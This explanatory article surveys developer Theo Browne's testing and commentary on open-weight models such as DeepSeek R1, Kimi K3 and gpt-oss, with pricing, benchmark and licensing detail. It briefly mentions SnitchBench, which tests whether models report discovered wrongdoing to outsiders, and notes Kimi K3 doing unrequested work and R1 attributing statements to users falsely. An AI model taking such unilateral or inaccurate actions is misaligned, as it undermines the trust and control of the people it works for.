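# Theo Browne on DeepSeek R1 and Open-Weight Models

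## Theo Browne, T3 Chat and the release of DeepSeek R1

Theo Browne, known online as Theo or t3dotgg, is a software developer who runs the AI chat service T3 Chat and hosts a YouTube channel where he tries out new AI models for an audience of programmers. Since January 2025 he has repeatedly covered open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He began with R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and went on to OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Browne builds software that depends on these models and pays to use them, but he is not a machine-learning researcher. Much of what he reports is what a customer can find out, namely whether a model solves a programming problem and how much the answer costs.

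### The channel and the company

Browne worked for five years at the streaming site Twitch and later founded Ping Labs, the start-up he now calls T3 Tools. AI Engineer's conference biography, *Theo Browne*, places the company in the Winter 2022 batch of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Its first product let livestreamers bring guests into a broadcast, but it never sold well. TBPN Digest's interview write-up, *Theo Browne on Ping Labs, building creator tools after Twitch* (2025), reports that sales peaked at $8,000 a month, with half of the top streamers using it. Browne also created the T3 Stack, a toolkit for building web applications in the TypeScript language.

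Browne started his YouTube channel to understand the creators he was selling to. In Indie Hackers' *Theo Browne on how he's bringing in over $1M/yr as a creator*, he recalls that programming videos catered too much to beginners and that he wanted to make some for experienced engineers. By June 2025 he had 446,000 subscribers and 782 videos, according to vidIQ's statistics page *Theo* (2025). The videos averaged half an hour and came out almost daily. He films them live on Twitch, where he can see viewers' messages and they correct him as he goes. In the R1 video, which is closer to a recorded working session than to a written review, he pastes in code, waits for models to finish and reads prices off the screen.

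Browne built T3 Chat as a faster alternative to DeepSeek's web app for V3, the open-weight predecessor of R1, because he thought the app was poor. In the transcript of his R1 video, GoTranscript's *DeepSeek AI* (2025), he calls V3 "one of the biggest inspirations" for the product and says T3 Chat originally supported only DeepSeek. When V3 slowed from more than 90 tokens (fragments of text) a second to a fraction of that, he switched the default to a small OpenAI model at the last minute. T3 Chat now offers models from many developers for a monthly subscription. Browne told Indie Hackers that it earned more in two weeks than all his other products combined, and that it later reached at least a million dollars in annual revenue.

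His second AI product, T3 Code, is a free, open-source program for working with AI coding agents. It had more than 60,000 users within a few months. He earns nothing from it because users connect their existing OpenAI or Anthropic subscriptions.

OpenAI invited Browne and four other developers to preview GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger who was also one of the five, writes that they signed a non-disclosure agreement and a video release, then spent a couple of paid hours experimenting with the models while a professional crew filmed them. A third guest, writing in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, remarked that Browne "changed tune post release". This change of opinion is a reason to give his later verdicts on a model more weight than his first ones.

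### What he stands to gain

T3 Chat is the interest most relevant to Browne's view of open-weight models. Subscribers pay a flat fee, $8 a month on the tier where he offered R1, while T3 Chat pays for the text that the models process, so Browne keeps more of the fee when model prices fall. By March 2026 T3 Chat's default model was Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, so a ban on Chinese models would have hurt his own product. The R1 video is also an advertisement, since he demonstrates the model inside T3 Chat and closes by inviting viewers to try the service.

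But he also resells closed models, which customers can reach only through the maker's own service or its licensed hosts. A customer who wants Claude is worth as much to him as one who wants DeepSeek, and he has little to gain from praising a model that will disappoint his subscribers. The conflict of interest therefore matters more for his claims about prices and policy than for his programming tests, which anyone with the same prompt can repeat.

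Browne told Indie Hackers that advertising, memberships and subscriptions on Twitter, YouTube and Twitch bring in about $21,000 a month against a payroll of more than $80,000, and that he relies on sponsors to cover the gap. G2I, which helps companies hire engineers, sponsored the R1 video. It does not sell AI models and has no obvious stake in which one wins. But sponsorship does reward a large audience, and Browne's titles reflect that. YouTube Summaries' *Kimi K3 scares frontier labs and the distillation debate* condenses a video that he had published as "Anthropic and OpenAI are terrified of Kimi".

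He is also an investor, with holdings in more than 100 start-ups according to TBPN Digest. One is Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. YouTube Summaries' *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) records that he disclosed the stake to viewers. He had also disclosed it two months earlier, in a video that criticised Cursor for failing to tell its customers about Kimi. The investment has not stopped him from criticising Cursor, but it does give him a financial reason to want American companies to remain free to build on Chinese models.

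### Open weights and open source

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve its predictions. According to Lockwood, in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them in each prediction step. Anyone with all the weights and computers large enough to hold them can run the model without asking its maker.

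Few people have such computers. Willison noted when DeepSeek's later model V3.2 appeared that it has 685 billion parameters and takes up 690 gigabytes. That is far too large for an ordinary laptop. Most people who use a large open-weight model therefore buy access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers. Several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price and speed. A model that someone runs on their own machine is called a local model and is usually much smaller.

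"Open source" is an older term from software, where it means that the public can read, change and rebuild a program from its source code. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and the code that processed it, which developers of open-weight models usually withhold. Someone with only the weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what text it was trained on.

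In January 2025, hardly anyone outside the field distinguished "open weight" from "open source". Browne called R1 open source throughout his video, though he told viewers that DeepSeek had not released everything it used in training. By March 2026, he was saying explicitly that open weight does not mean open source.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, as another YouTuber reported at the time in GoTranscript's *DeepSeek R1* (2025). This licence, one of the most permissive in software, lets anyone use, alter and sell the work provided they keep the copyright notice, so a company could sell a product built on R1 without paying DeepSeek. Other developers of open-weight models attach conditions, and Moonshot's conditions became the subject of the dispute over Cursor.

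### Tokens and reasoning

Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Developers and hosts bill by the token and list their prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, nearly thirty times R1's $2.19. *Three takeaways from DeepSeek's big week* credited this gap with drawing wide attention to falling prices.

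The cost of a task depends on how much a model writes as well as on its list price. At $60 per million tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs six cents. If the model first writes 9,000 tokens of working, the same answer costs sixty cents. Businesses pay this full cost per task, and Browne came to rely on it more as models wrote more.

A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before answering, whereas an ordinary model starts its answer at once. In these steps, the model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it. The text of the steps is called its reasoning trace. Browne told viewers that such a model adds its own question about how it would solve the problem, then works through the steps. This describes the output fairly well, but not how R1 came to produce it, since nobody inserts such a question.

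DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Lockwood names the method as group relative policy optimization. In rough outline, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

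Models can learn to reason without anyone writing down what good reasoning looks like. In a December 2025 review quoted by Willison, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy observed that models trained on automatically checkable problems "spontaneously develop strategies" that people see as reasoning, such as breaking a problem into smaller calculations. DeepSeek's reasoning traces also grew longer during training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, read the published chart as close to a straight line and presumed that more training would have lengthened the traces further.

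OpenAI showed users of o1 only brief summaries of its reasoning. DeepSeek showed the whole trace for R1, and could not have hidden it for long, since anyone could run the weights. This mattered to Browne as a programmer because when the model made a mistake, he could see where its reasoning went wrong and write a better prompt.

Two more terms, tool calling and distillation, recur in his later videos. In tool calling, a model sends structured requests to other software, such as an instruction to open a file or run a search. Coding agents depend on it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and released them alongside the original. When Browne said people were already running R1 on their phones, he was referring to one of these smaller models, not the original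 671-billion-parameter model.

### January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *DeepSeek Rising* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss. V3 made few headlines. Browne used it, liked it and considered making a video about it, but decided there was not quite enough to cover.

R1 was different because it resembled OpenAI's o1, which was then the best-known reasoning model and was closed. DeepSeek reported results comparable to o1's in mathematics and programming, published a paper on its methods and released the weights for free. It also offered R1 on its own servers at a small fraction of OpenAI's price.

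On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train and run their models, fell by about 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025), published that day, linked the fall to DeepSeek's claim that it had matched leading models at far lower cost and with far fewer Nvidia chips. The reasoning was that if other companies could do the same, they would buy fewer chips.

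The fall shows what investors feared on one day, but it is weak evidence about the quality of R1. The model was only a week old, so investors had little experience with it. The fall did not erase Nvidia's earlier gains. Jeff Geerling pointed out in *How is Deepseek R1 on a Raspberry Pi?* that the shares still stood at eight times their 2023 price. Investors could also have drawn the opposite conclusion, that cheaper models would attract more users and so need more chips. Browne argued partly along those lines, telling viewers that R1's price changed when it made sense to use a strong model at all.

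Browne never mentions the share fall in the R1 video, perhaps because he recorded it beforehand. GoTranscript added the transcript on 29 January under the title "Deepseek R1 Is Really, Really Good", so he published the video between 20 and 29 January. A social-media post by devopscats, dated to about 25 January by its identifier, links to a YouTube video titled "OpenAI is terrified (there's finally a great open source LLM)". This is probably the same video, since Browne begins the transcript by saying that OpenAI "should be scared right now", but the post does not name the channel. If it is the same video, he recorded it before the shares fell.

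### The videos in order of date

- 20 to 29 January 2025: the R1 video, which survives word for word in GoTranscript's copy.
- After 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini: *o3-mini is really good (but does it beat deepseek?)* (2025), a follow-up that compares the two companies' reasoning models.
- About 21 March 2026: a video on Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. Browne mentions that he is filming on a Saturday, and he reads out a statement from Moonshot that Willison (2026) reproduced on Friday 20 March.
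- About 24 May 2026: a video on the next version, Composer 2.5. The date is that of the YouTube Summaries digest, so the video may be slightly older.
- Second half of July 2026: "Anthropic and OpenAI are terrified of Kimi", which followed the launch of Kimi K3 in the middle of that month and which YouTube Summaries condensed.

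## What Browne found when he tried the models

Browne usually tests a model on work he can check himself by running the code it writes. The simplest of these tests is in the R1 video, where he gave four models the same programming puzzle.

### The Advent of Code test

The puzzle came from Advent of Code, a series of programming problems that appears every December. Browne chose day 12 of 2021, in which the solver counts the routes from start to end through a map of connected caves. A route may pass through a large cave any number of times but through a small one only once. The second part allows each route to visit one small cave twice, which makes the count much larger. Browne wanted the solution in the programming language Rust.

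In GoTranscript's copy of the video, his one-line prompt names the year, day and language. He did not paste in the puzzle, so each model had to recall the rules from its training data before it could work out a method.

Browne tried OpenAI's o1 first, and its program gave an answer he accepted as correct. R1 showed far more of its reasoning and ran for 291 seconds, but its output stopped partway through the code. Browne had just said he was worried that T3 Chat, his own service, would reach its time limit, so the service may well have caused the cutoff rather than the model. He asked V3 to finish the program, and the finished version worked. Claude and GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, both failed on the same prompt.

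A viewer of the live stream then suggested giving R1's reasoning to Claude. Browne copied the whole trace, pasted it after the original request and introduced it as some thoughts on how to do the puzzle. This time Claude's program worked.

Browne concluded that reasoning models can solve problems that ordinary ones can't. A single attempt at one puzzle is weak evidence for this, because language models choose their words partly at random. A model that solves only 5% of such puzzles could pass by luck, and one that solves 95% could fail. The results across the four models are somewhat better evidence. Both reasoning models passed and the other two failed, which would happen only one time in sixteen if each model had an even chance of passing. However, R1 passed only if we count the code that V3 wrote for it.

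The Claude result is the most interesting part of the test and the hardest to interpret. R1's trace contained both a reconstruction of the puzzle's rules and a method for solving it. Claude may have failed at first because it had the rules wrong, in which case the trace helped by supplying them, or it may have had the rules right and needed the method. Browne could have separated these explanations by giving Claude the puzzle's text without the trace, and ruled out luck by running Claude a few more times, but he did neither.

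### R1's price and its rank

Browne's claims about prices were better supported, because he read the figures out from the companies' published rates. For V3 he used the higher rates that DeepSeek was about to introduce.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 |
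| DeepSeek V3 | $0.27 | $1.10 |

R1 cost about 96% less than o1 for both input and output, as Browne said. A 10,000-token answer that cost 60 cents from o1 would have cost a little over two cents from R1. He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because neither was a reasoning model and he thought they were similar in quality. V3 was 91% cheaper for input and 93% cheaper for output.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, confirmed the R1 and o1 prices in *On DeepSeek's r1*. But he argued that someone who wanted only the final answer would find R1 closer to ten times cheaper than thirty, because customers also pay for its reasoning trace, which by R1's own estimate makes up 60% to 80% of its tokens. This correction looks mistaken, because OpenAI also charged for o1's hidden reasoning. A measurement he quotes supports the larger figure. On PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles,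 the researcher Kartik Valmeekam found that R1 was 21 times cheaper than o1-preview, the early version of o1, with similar results.

The same benchmark gives less support to Browne's remark that R1 was cheaper than Claude. Sonnet's list prices were five to seven times R1's, but Sonnet cost only about a fifth as much to run on PlanBench because it wrote far fewer tokens. Sonnet did badly on the puzzles, though, so the saving was not worth much.

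Near the end of the video, Browne told viewers that for $8 a month they could now have "benchmarks wise, the best model ever built". DeepSeek had claimed only to match o1, and the one coding score Browne singled out, from the programming-contest site Codeforces, put R1 level with OpenAI's best.

Mowshowitz judged at the time that R1 was "still a notch below o1" in the quality of its output, and further behind o1 Pro, a more expensive version. The outside tests he collected were mixed. R1 scored 67% on one tester's private benchmark and o1-preview scored 58%, but o1-preview was by then out of date. Another tester thought o1 was clearly ahead, especially in long exchanges, where R1 tended to claim that the user had told it things they hadn't. Browne's ranking was an overstatement, but the evidence did support the claim that R1 came close to o1 for about a twenty-seventh of the price.

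### Kimi K2 and tool calling

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model, in July 2025. It appealed to programmers mainly for its tool calling, at which Anthropic's Claude models were then the most reliable. Browne's argument about Kimi K2 is available as a paraphrase in *Kimi K2*, by Kilo, a company that makes an AI coding tool.

Browne thought K2 could do for tool calling what R1 had done for reasoning. DeepSeek had published a model that showed its reasoning, which gave every other developer reasoning traces to train on. Similarly, anyone could run K2 and record as many well-formed tool calls as they liked. Other developers would train their models on these examples, and Anthropic would lose an advantage that had been hard to copy. Browne therefore expected K2 to matter as much as R1 in the long run, even though it attracted less attention.

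The argument depends on K2's tool calls being good enough to learn from. Kilo tried the model on a live web application and found that it could edit files, call outside services and update a database in sequence without losing track, though it once kept calling the same service until someone stopped it. Kilo also found K2 weak at planning, and recommended having Claude Sonnet 4 design the work and K2 carry it out. *Born To Be Agentic*, an article on the release, reports Moonshot's own comparison with six other models. K2 beat both open-weight models on tool use and several other skills, but was middling against the four closed ones. So K2 could provide plenty of usable examples, though not the best available.

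Open-weight models got much better at tool calling over the following year. In November 2025, Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, and Willison wondered whether it might be the first open-weight model to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models in long runs of tool calls. By Moonshot's own figures, it still trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in software engineering, scoring 71.3% to Claude's 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real bugs in existing programs.

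It is much harder to show that K2's examples caused the improvement. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, and Moonshot could improve its own models without training on K2's output. In the best-documented case of another company building on Kimi, Cursor started from K2.5's weights, rather than K2's examples, and trained them further on its own data. In Browne's opinion, Anthropic did not lose its lead either. He still ranked its Fable first for coding in July 2026, according to YouTube Summaries. He was right that open-weight models would learn to use tools dependably, but his explanation of how this would happen remains unproven.

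### OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described the larger one as nearly equal to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on core reasoning tests. Both were small compared with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. The larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, while the smaller has 21 billion and can run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory.

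By then Browne had his own benchmark, SnitchBench, which tests whether models that come across wrongdoing report it to outsiders such as the press. Willison estimated that a full run would cost around $10. No SnitchBench result for gpt-oss has been found, nor has any other first-hand comment by Browne on the two models.

Other programmers did publish their impressions. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, ran the smaller model on his Mac, where it used about 12 gigabytes of memory and wrote a playable version of Space Invaders after eleven seconds of reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, it spent nearly six minutes on a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. He thought OpenAI probably now had the best open-weight models, but left open how well they would handle the dozens or hundreds of tool calls in a typical coding session. OpenAI's own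 figures for tool calling were encouraging. In a simulated customer-service test, the larger model scored 67.8%, compared with 65.6% for o4-mini and 70.4% for o3, a stronger closed model.

gpt-oss-120b did less well in independent tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines each new model's scores on a standard set of tests into an index, placed it behind o4-mini. Willison (2025) quotes the company's finding that the model also scored below two considerably larger models, DeepSeek's updated R1 (59) and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B (64). The gap was wider on Aider Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, where gpt-oss-120b scored 41.8%, against 56.9% for R1 and 59.1% for Kimi K2 (Smol AI, 2025).

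Some of the poor results may have come from the hosts. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a tester who used gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts. The model scored 35.5% when OpenRouter picked the host and 40.2% when the tester chose Fireworks, supposedly with the same weights. So anyone who tries an open-weight model through a host, as Browne generally does, is also testing the host's set-up.

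### A day with Kimi K3

Browne spent a full day building with Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly after its launch and before its weights were available, using Moonshot's own service. YouTube Summaries' *Kimi K3* summarizes the resulting video, which he titled "Kimi K3 is the best model ever made (sometimes)". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and accepts images as well as text.

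The longest job was porting the old code of ping.gg, Browne's first product, to a newer setup. He wrote a prompt of a paragraph and a half and left K3 to work alone. It ran for more than three hours and completed 122 tasks before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Browne had never seen an open-weight model stay coherent for so long. The run is good evidence of persistence, and is far harder to explain by memory or luck than one correct answer to a well-known puzzle. It is weaker evidence of quality, since the number of completed tasks does not measure how much of the new code worked.

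K3 also did well at visual work. It could take a screenshot of a page it had built, look for faults and correct them. Browne asked for five new designs for the T3 Code website and thought the results were slightly better than those of OpenAI's models and slightly worse than Claude's. When he asked for a darker sidebar in one of his own products, he preferred K3's version to the existing one. K3 also built a working 3D browser game with sound and textures. In a test closer to everyday programming, it fixed configuration files, submitted its changes for review with before-and-after screenshots, and reported and corrected its own mistakes.

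K3's main fault was that it was slow. It produced about 20 tokens a second, and Artificial Analysis found that it used around 23,000 tokens per task on average, so an average task would take about 19 minutes. Browne also found K3 too prone to doing things he had not asked for, and it sometimes answered its own helper programs instead of him.

Browne considered K3 the first open-weight model to belong with the strongest closed ones, though slightly less pleasant to use than the best of them. His early praise of GPT-5 had not lasted. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he explained in a later video that the released model was not the one he had tested. He had no such early access to K3 and used the same public service as everyone else. In his second K3 video, later that month, he kept the same opinion but gave a more exact ranking for coding, with Fable first, GPT-5.6 second,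 and K3 and xAI's Grok 4.5 roughly tied for third.

### The gap between open and closed models

Outside measurements broadly agree with that ranking. Artificial Analysis gave K3 an index score of 57, the third highest of the models it had tested, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. YouTube Summaries also reports that K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new programming tasks described in short, ordinary requests, behind Sol at 73% and Fable at 70%.

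The DeepSWE figures call for caution, partly because Browne is an investor in Data Curve, the company behind the benchmark. The K3 summary also places K3 ahead of GPT-5.5, but YouTube Summaries' *OpenAI crushed Anthropic on a benchmark that actually matches reality*, which covers a video he made before K3, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 70%. Either the test conditions changed or one of the summaries is wrong. Still, the open-weight models improved too much for this discrepancy to explain. In the earlier video, none of them had reached half of the previous best score.

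People who voted on the models' work were even more enthusiastic. Arena, a company that shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer, ranked K3 above Fable 5 in coding. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, discussed the result with The Information. Such votes reward work that looks good at first sight, which is also where Browne found K3 strongest, but they are a weaker guide to how a model handles a three-hour migration. Willison (2026) wrote that K3 had shown open-weight models could go "toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones, while Platformer's *China has a new top model* called it very good but suspected it was overhyped.

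Before K3, the gap was easier to see. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single scale, scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 149.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, at 157.9. V4 Pro also scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7), which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

K3 narrowed the gap with the leading models but did not close it. Browne agreed with an OpenAI employee that K3 was on a par with the best models of the first quarter of 2026, according to YouTube Summaries. That would put it roughly four to six months behind.

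At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. The delay is about the same as for R1, which appeared four months after o1-preview.

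## What open models cost in use and what developers can do with them

### Speed on T3 Chat

Browne learned early that a low list price was not enough, when V3 slowed down on T3 Chat. By the time of the R1 video, DeepSeek's own service had slowed from more than 90 tokens a second to about 40, according to GoTranscript. A 700-token answer, or roughly 500 words, takes about eight seconds at the higher speed and more than 17 at the lower one. People using a chat service notice the difference because they watch the text appear.

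Because V3 is open-weight, other companies could run it too. Several did, including Together and Fireworks, but Browne found none that reached 30 tokens a second at the time, and some produced only about ten. Only OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud could sell GPT-4o mini, the closed "dumber model" he chose as the new default, but on Azure he usually got 180 to 200 tokens a second.

R1 was still cheap enough to include in the $8 plan. A month's fee would pay for about 360 R1 answers of 10,000 tokens each, compared with 13 from o1. Speed matters less for a reasoning model, since people who choose one for a hard problem expect to wait.

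Browne blamed V3's slowdown on heavy traffic. By March 2026, T3 Chat's default was Kimi K2, a later open-weight model that he praised for its speed and prose. He kept it as the default even after Moonshot released K2.5, which he thought was smarter but wrote slightly worse.

### Open-weight models and local models

In mid-2026, Browne made a video called "I need to rant about local models". According to the summary *Open weight is great, local models are overrated*, he complained that people celebrate each strong open-weight release as if they could run it at home. His example was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. He thought the model had nearly caught up with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

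GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at full precision, with two bytes for each parameter. Developers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, though this lowers its quality somewhat. GLM-5.2 shrinks to about 400 gigabytes this way, or around 200 in the most heavily reduced versions. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of its own memory. Adding ordinary memory to the computer helps little, because the graphics chip reads it much more slowly than the card's own memory.

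MacBooks and a few small desktop machines share one pool of memory between the main processor and the graphics chip, so they can hold larger models. But 128 gigabytes, which added about $3,000 to the price of a MacBook, is too little for GLM-5.2. These machines are also slow. Browne put Nvidia's DGX Spark at about 12 tokens a second.

A machine with four of Nvidia's professional RTX Pro 6000 cards cost about $75,000, not including electricity. Its 384 gigabytes of graphics memory was almost enough for the 400-gigabyte version. Browne estimated that powering a single 5090 day and night in San Francisco cost about $5 a day, or close to $2,000 a year. By his figures, a typical benchmark task on a hosted copy of GLM-5.2 cost about $4, so $75,000 would buy almost 19,000 tasks, or 51 a day for a year.

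A heavy user might get through that many, but probably not on one machine. Browne runs from one to 40 AI agents at a time, and he argued that a computer able to run one instance of GLM-5.2 could not run ten. Someone who buys enough hardware for the busiest hour leaves most of it idle for the rest of the day. Browne went too far in also dismissing batching, in which one copy of a model works on several requests together, since hosts use it to serve their customers. But each extra request needs memory for its own text, and a machine that can barely hold the weights has little to spare.

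Smaller models can run on home computers, but they are weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to compare the best models for machines of different sizes. The best open-weight model of any size scored three points below the overall leader, the best model that runs on one server was ten points below, and the best for a single graphics processor was 23 points below.

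People who run their own models for privacy or control may not expect to save money or match the best closed models. Dubach (2026) points out in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that an organisation with its own copy can keep sensitive material on its premises, adapt the model to a particular task and keep working if a supplier fails. A company or its government can cut off access to a closed model, but not to weights that people have already downloaded. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on the phone itself, where there is no signal to reach a much better model in a data centre.

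Browne concedes that customers give up privacy when they rent, though he hopes secure computing hardware will eventually solve the problem. He also likes phones that summarise messages without sending them to a server, despite the drain on the battery. His argument works best against people who want to save money by replacing Claude or GPT for demanding programming, and has little force against someone who cannot send their data elsewhere.

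Running a model takes work even for those users, and Dubach warns that keeping it in-house does not automatically make it secure. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

### Competition among hosts

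Hardly anyone can run the best open-weight models themselves, but Browne argues that publishing the weights still helps ordinary customers because it lets hosts compete. Many companies can offer GLM-5.2, while a company would need a licence to sell Opus for less than Anthropic does. On OpenRouter, he found hosts such as Fireworks and DeepInfra offering GLM-5.2 at different prices and speeds. Hosts also avoid most of the problems of a home machine. They share each machine among many customers, so it spends less time idle, and they can build where electricity is cheap.

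The first prices for Kimi K3 gave this argument little support. On 27 July, as Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers already offered the model through OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Launch prices are a weak test, since the hosts had hardly had time to make K3 run more efficiently, but having seven sellers did not by itself lower the price. K3 is also expensive to host. Browne's first review put the requirement at 64 or more of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which keeps many smaller companies out.

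Open weights don't stop a developer from raising its own prices. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its list price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August 2026. Customers of a closed model can only pay such an increase or change models, but DeepSeek's customers could also move to another host of the same weights if one offered a better price.

Dubach makes a more cautious and more defensible version of Browne's claim, that open weights cap prices even if most customers never run a model themselves. If Moonshot charged far more than K3 cost to run, another company could profit by offering the same model for less. The cap may still be high when a model needs dozens of expensive chips.

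Usage figures show that many customers choose open-weight models when switching is easy. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by tokens, had open weights. But the figures cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The cost of a finished task

Browne also warned that hosted open-weight models save less than their list prices suggest. GLM-5.2 cost $3 per million output tokens, about an eighth of Claude Opus 4.8's $25. But on DeepSWE, the programming benchmark, he reported that a task cost about $4 with GLM-5.2 and $8 with Opus, only a twofold difference.

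The difference comes from the number of tokens. If customers paid only for output, $4 would buy about 1.3 million tokens from GLM-5.2 and $8 would buy 320,000 from Opus, a ratio of about four to one. Browne roughly estimated that open-weight models produced three times as much output. Input probably accounts for some of the remaining difference, because a coding agent sends much of the earlier conversation back to the model at every step.

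Extra tokens also take time. A model that writes three times as much at a 20% higher speed takes two and a half times as long. Customers pay for failed attempts too. Browne cited DeepSWE scores of 30% for a Kimi model that preceded K3 and 52% for a leading closed model. If GLM-5.2 and Opus had those success rates, each solved task would cost about $13 with GLM-5.2 and $15 with Opus, and most of the saving would disappear.

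According to YouTube Summaries, Browne made a similar calculation for K3 in his second video about it. K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6's, but it used about twice as many, so a task cost about the same. K3 also produced tokens at half the speed, so a task took about four times as long.

This seems to contradict his first K3 review, where he said a heavy day's work cost about $63, far less than he usually spent on Fable and OpenAI's models. Both statements could be true, because his usual spending included Fable, which costs much more per token than K3, and he did not give the same day's work to the other models. K3's slow speed also limits how much a user can spend in a day. At the 20 tokens a second he reported, one agent writing continuously for 24 hours would produce about 1.7 million tokens, which would cost $26 at K3's output price. The later comparison is more useful to someone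 choosing between K3 and GPT-5.6 because it accounts for the number of tokens used.

The fourfold delay is less certain because speed depends on the host as well as the model. Dubach cites Artificial Analysis, which measured K3 at about 62 tokens a second around 19 July, three times the speed in Browne's first review.

Dubach's bill shows how little the output price can matter. His coding session with K3 cost $7.18 for 115 requests. The model read 13.64 million tokens and wrote only 82,307. About 95% of the input had already appeared in earlier requests, so the host could reuse its previous work and charge the lower "cached" rate of $0.30 per million tokens. Output cost about $1.23, or 17% of the bill, while cached input made up more than half.

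At Anthropic's list prices, the same tokens would have cost $11.96 with Opus 4.8 and $23.92 with Fable 5. That makes K3 40% cheaper than Opus, but Dubach did not run the work on Opus and says Opus might have used a different number of tokens. If Opus had needed half as many, it would have cost about $6, less than K3. A business can't tell from his session or Browne's estimates which model would be cheaper for its own work. It would have to run the same sample of that work on both models and compare the bills.

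### Cursor and Composer 2

A developer can also retrain an open-weight model and sell the result. Browne's main example is Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of Opus's price.

Browne explained that Cursor needed such a model because it was buying Claude at Anthropic's full rates while competing with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. By Cursor's estimate, a Claude Code customer on the $200 monthly plan could use about $5,000 worth of computing. Cursor could not match that offer while paying list price. But it had many coding sessions from users who had allowed it to train on their data, and a model trained on these would be cheaper to provide.

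Browne reported Cursor's estimate that only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the original Kimi model, with the rest going into retraining, though he doubted that Cursor knew exactly how much Moonshot had used. For the next version, Composer 2.5, YouTube Summaries gives Kimi's share as about 15%. Browne thought the retraining had made Kimi much better at code and worse at other things. Composer 2 still made silly mistakes and sometimes needed correcting, but he found it "so cheap and so fast" that he enjoyed using it. In Cursor's published results, it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

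Cursor had not told its customers that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. A user found out when a model name containing "Kimi K2.5" appeared in data from Cursor's service. Some Moonshot employees were also surprised and posted questions about it, which they later deleted. Kimi's licence required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Browne initially thought Cursor had broken this rule.

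Cursor replied that it was complying through its agreement with Fireworks, which hosted the model and provided the system for retraining it. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor and confirmed that the commercial arrangement was authorised. That largely settled the licence dispute between the two companies, but it did not resolve the complaint about disclosure, because customers had still paid for a model without knowing where it came from. Browne also pointed out that no court had tested the clause, and that a large company might avoid it by buying the model through an intermediary.

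### How Kimi's licence tightened

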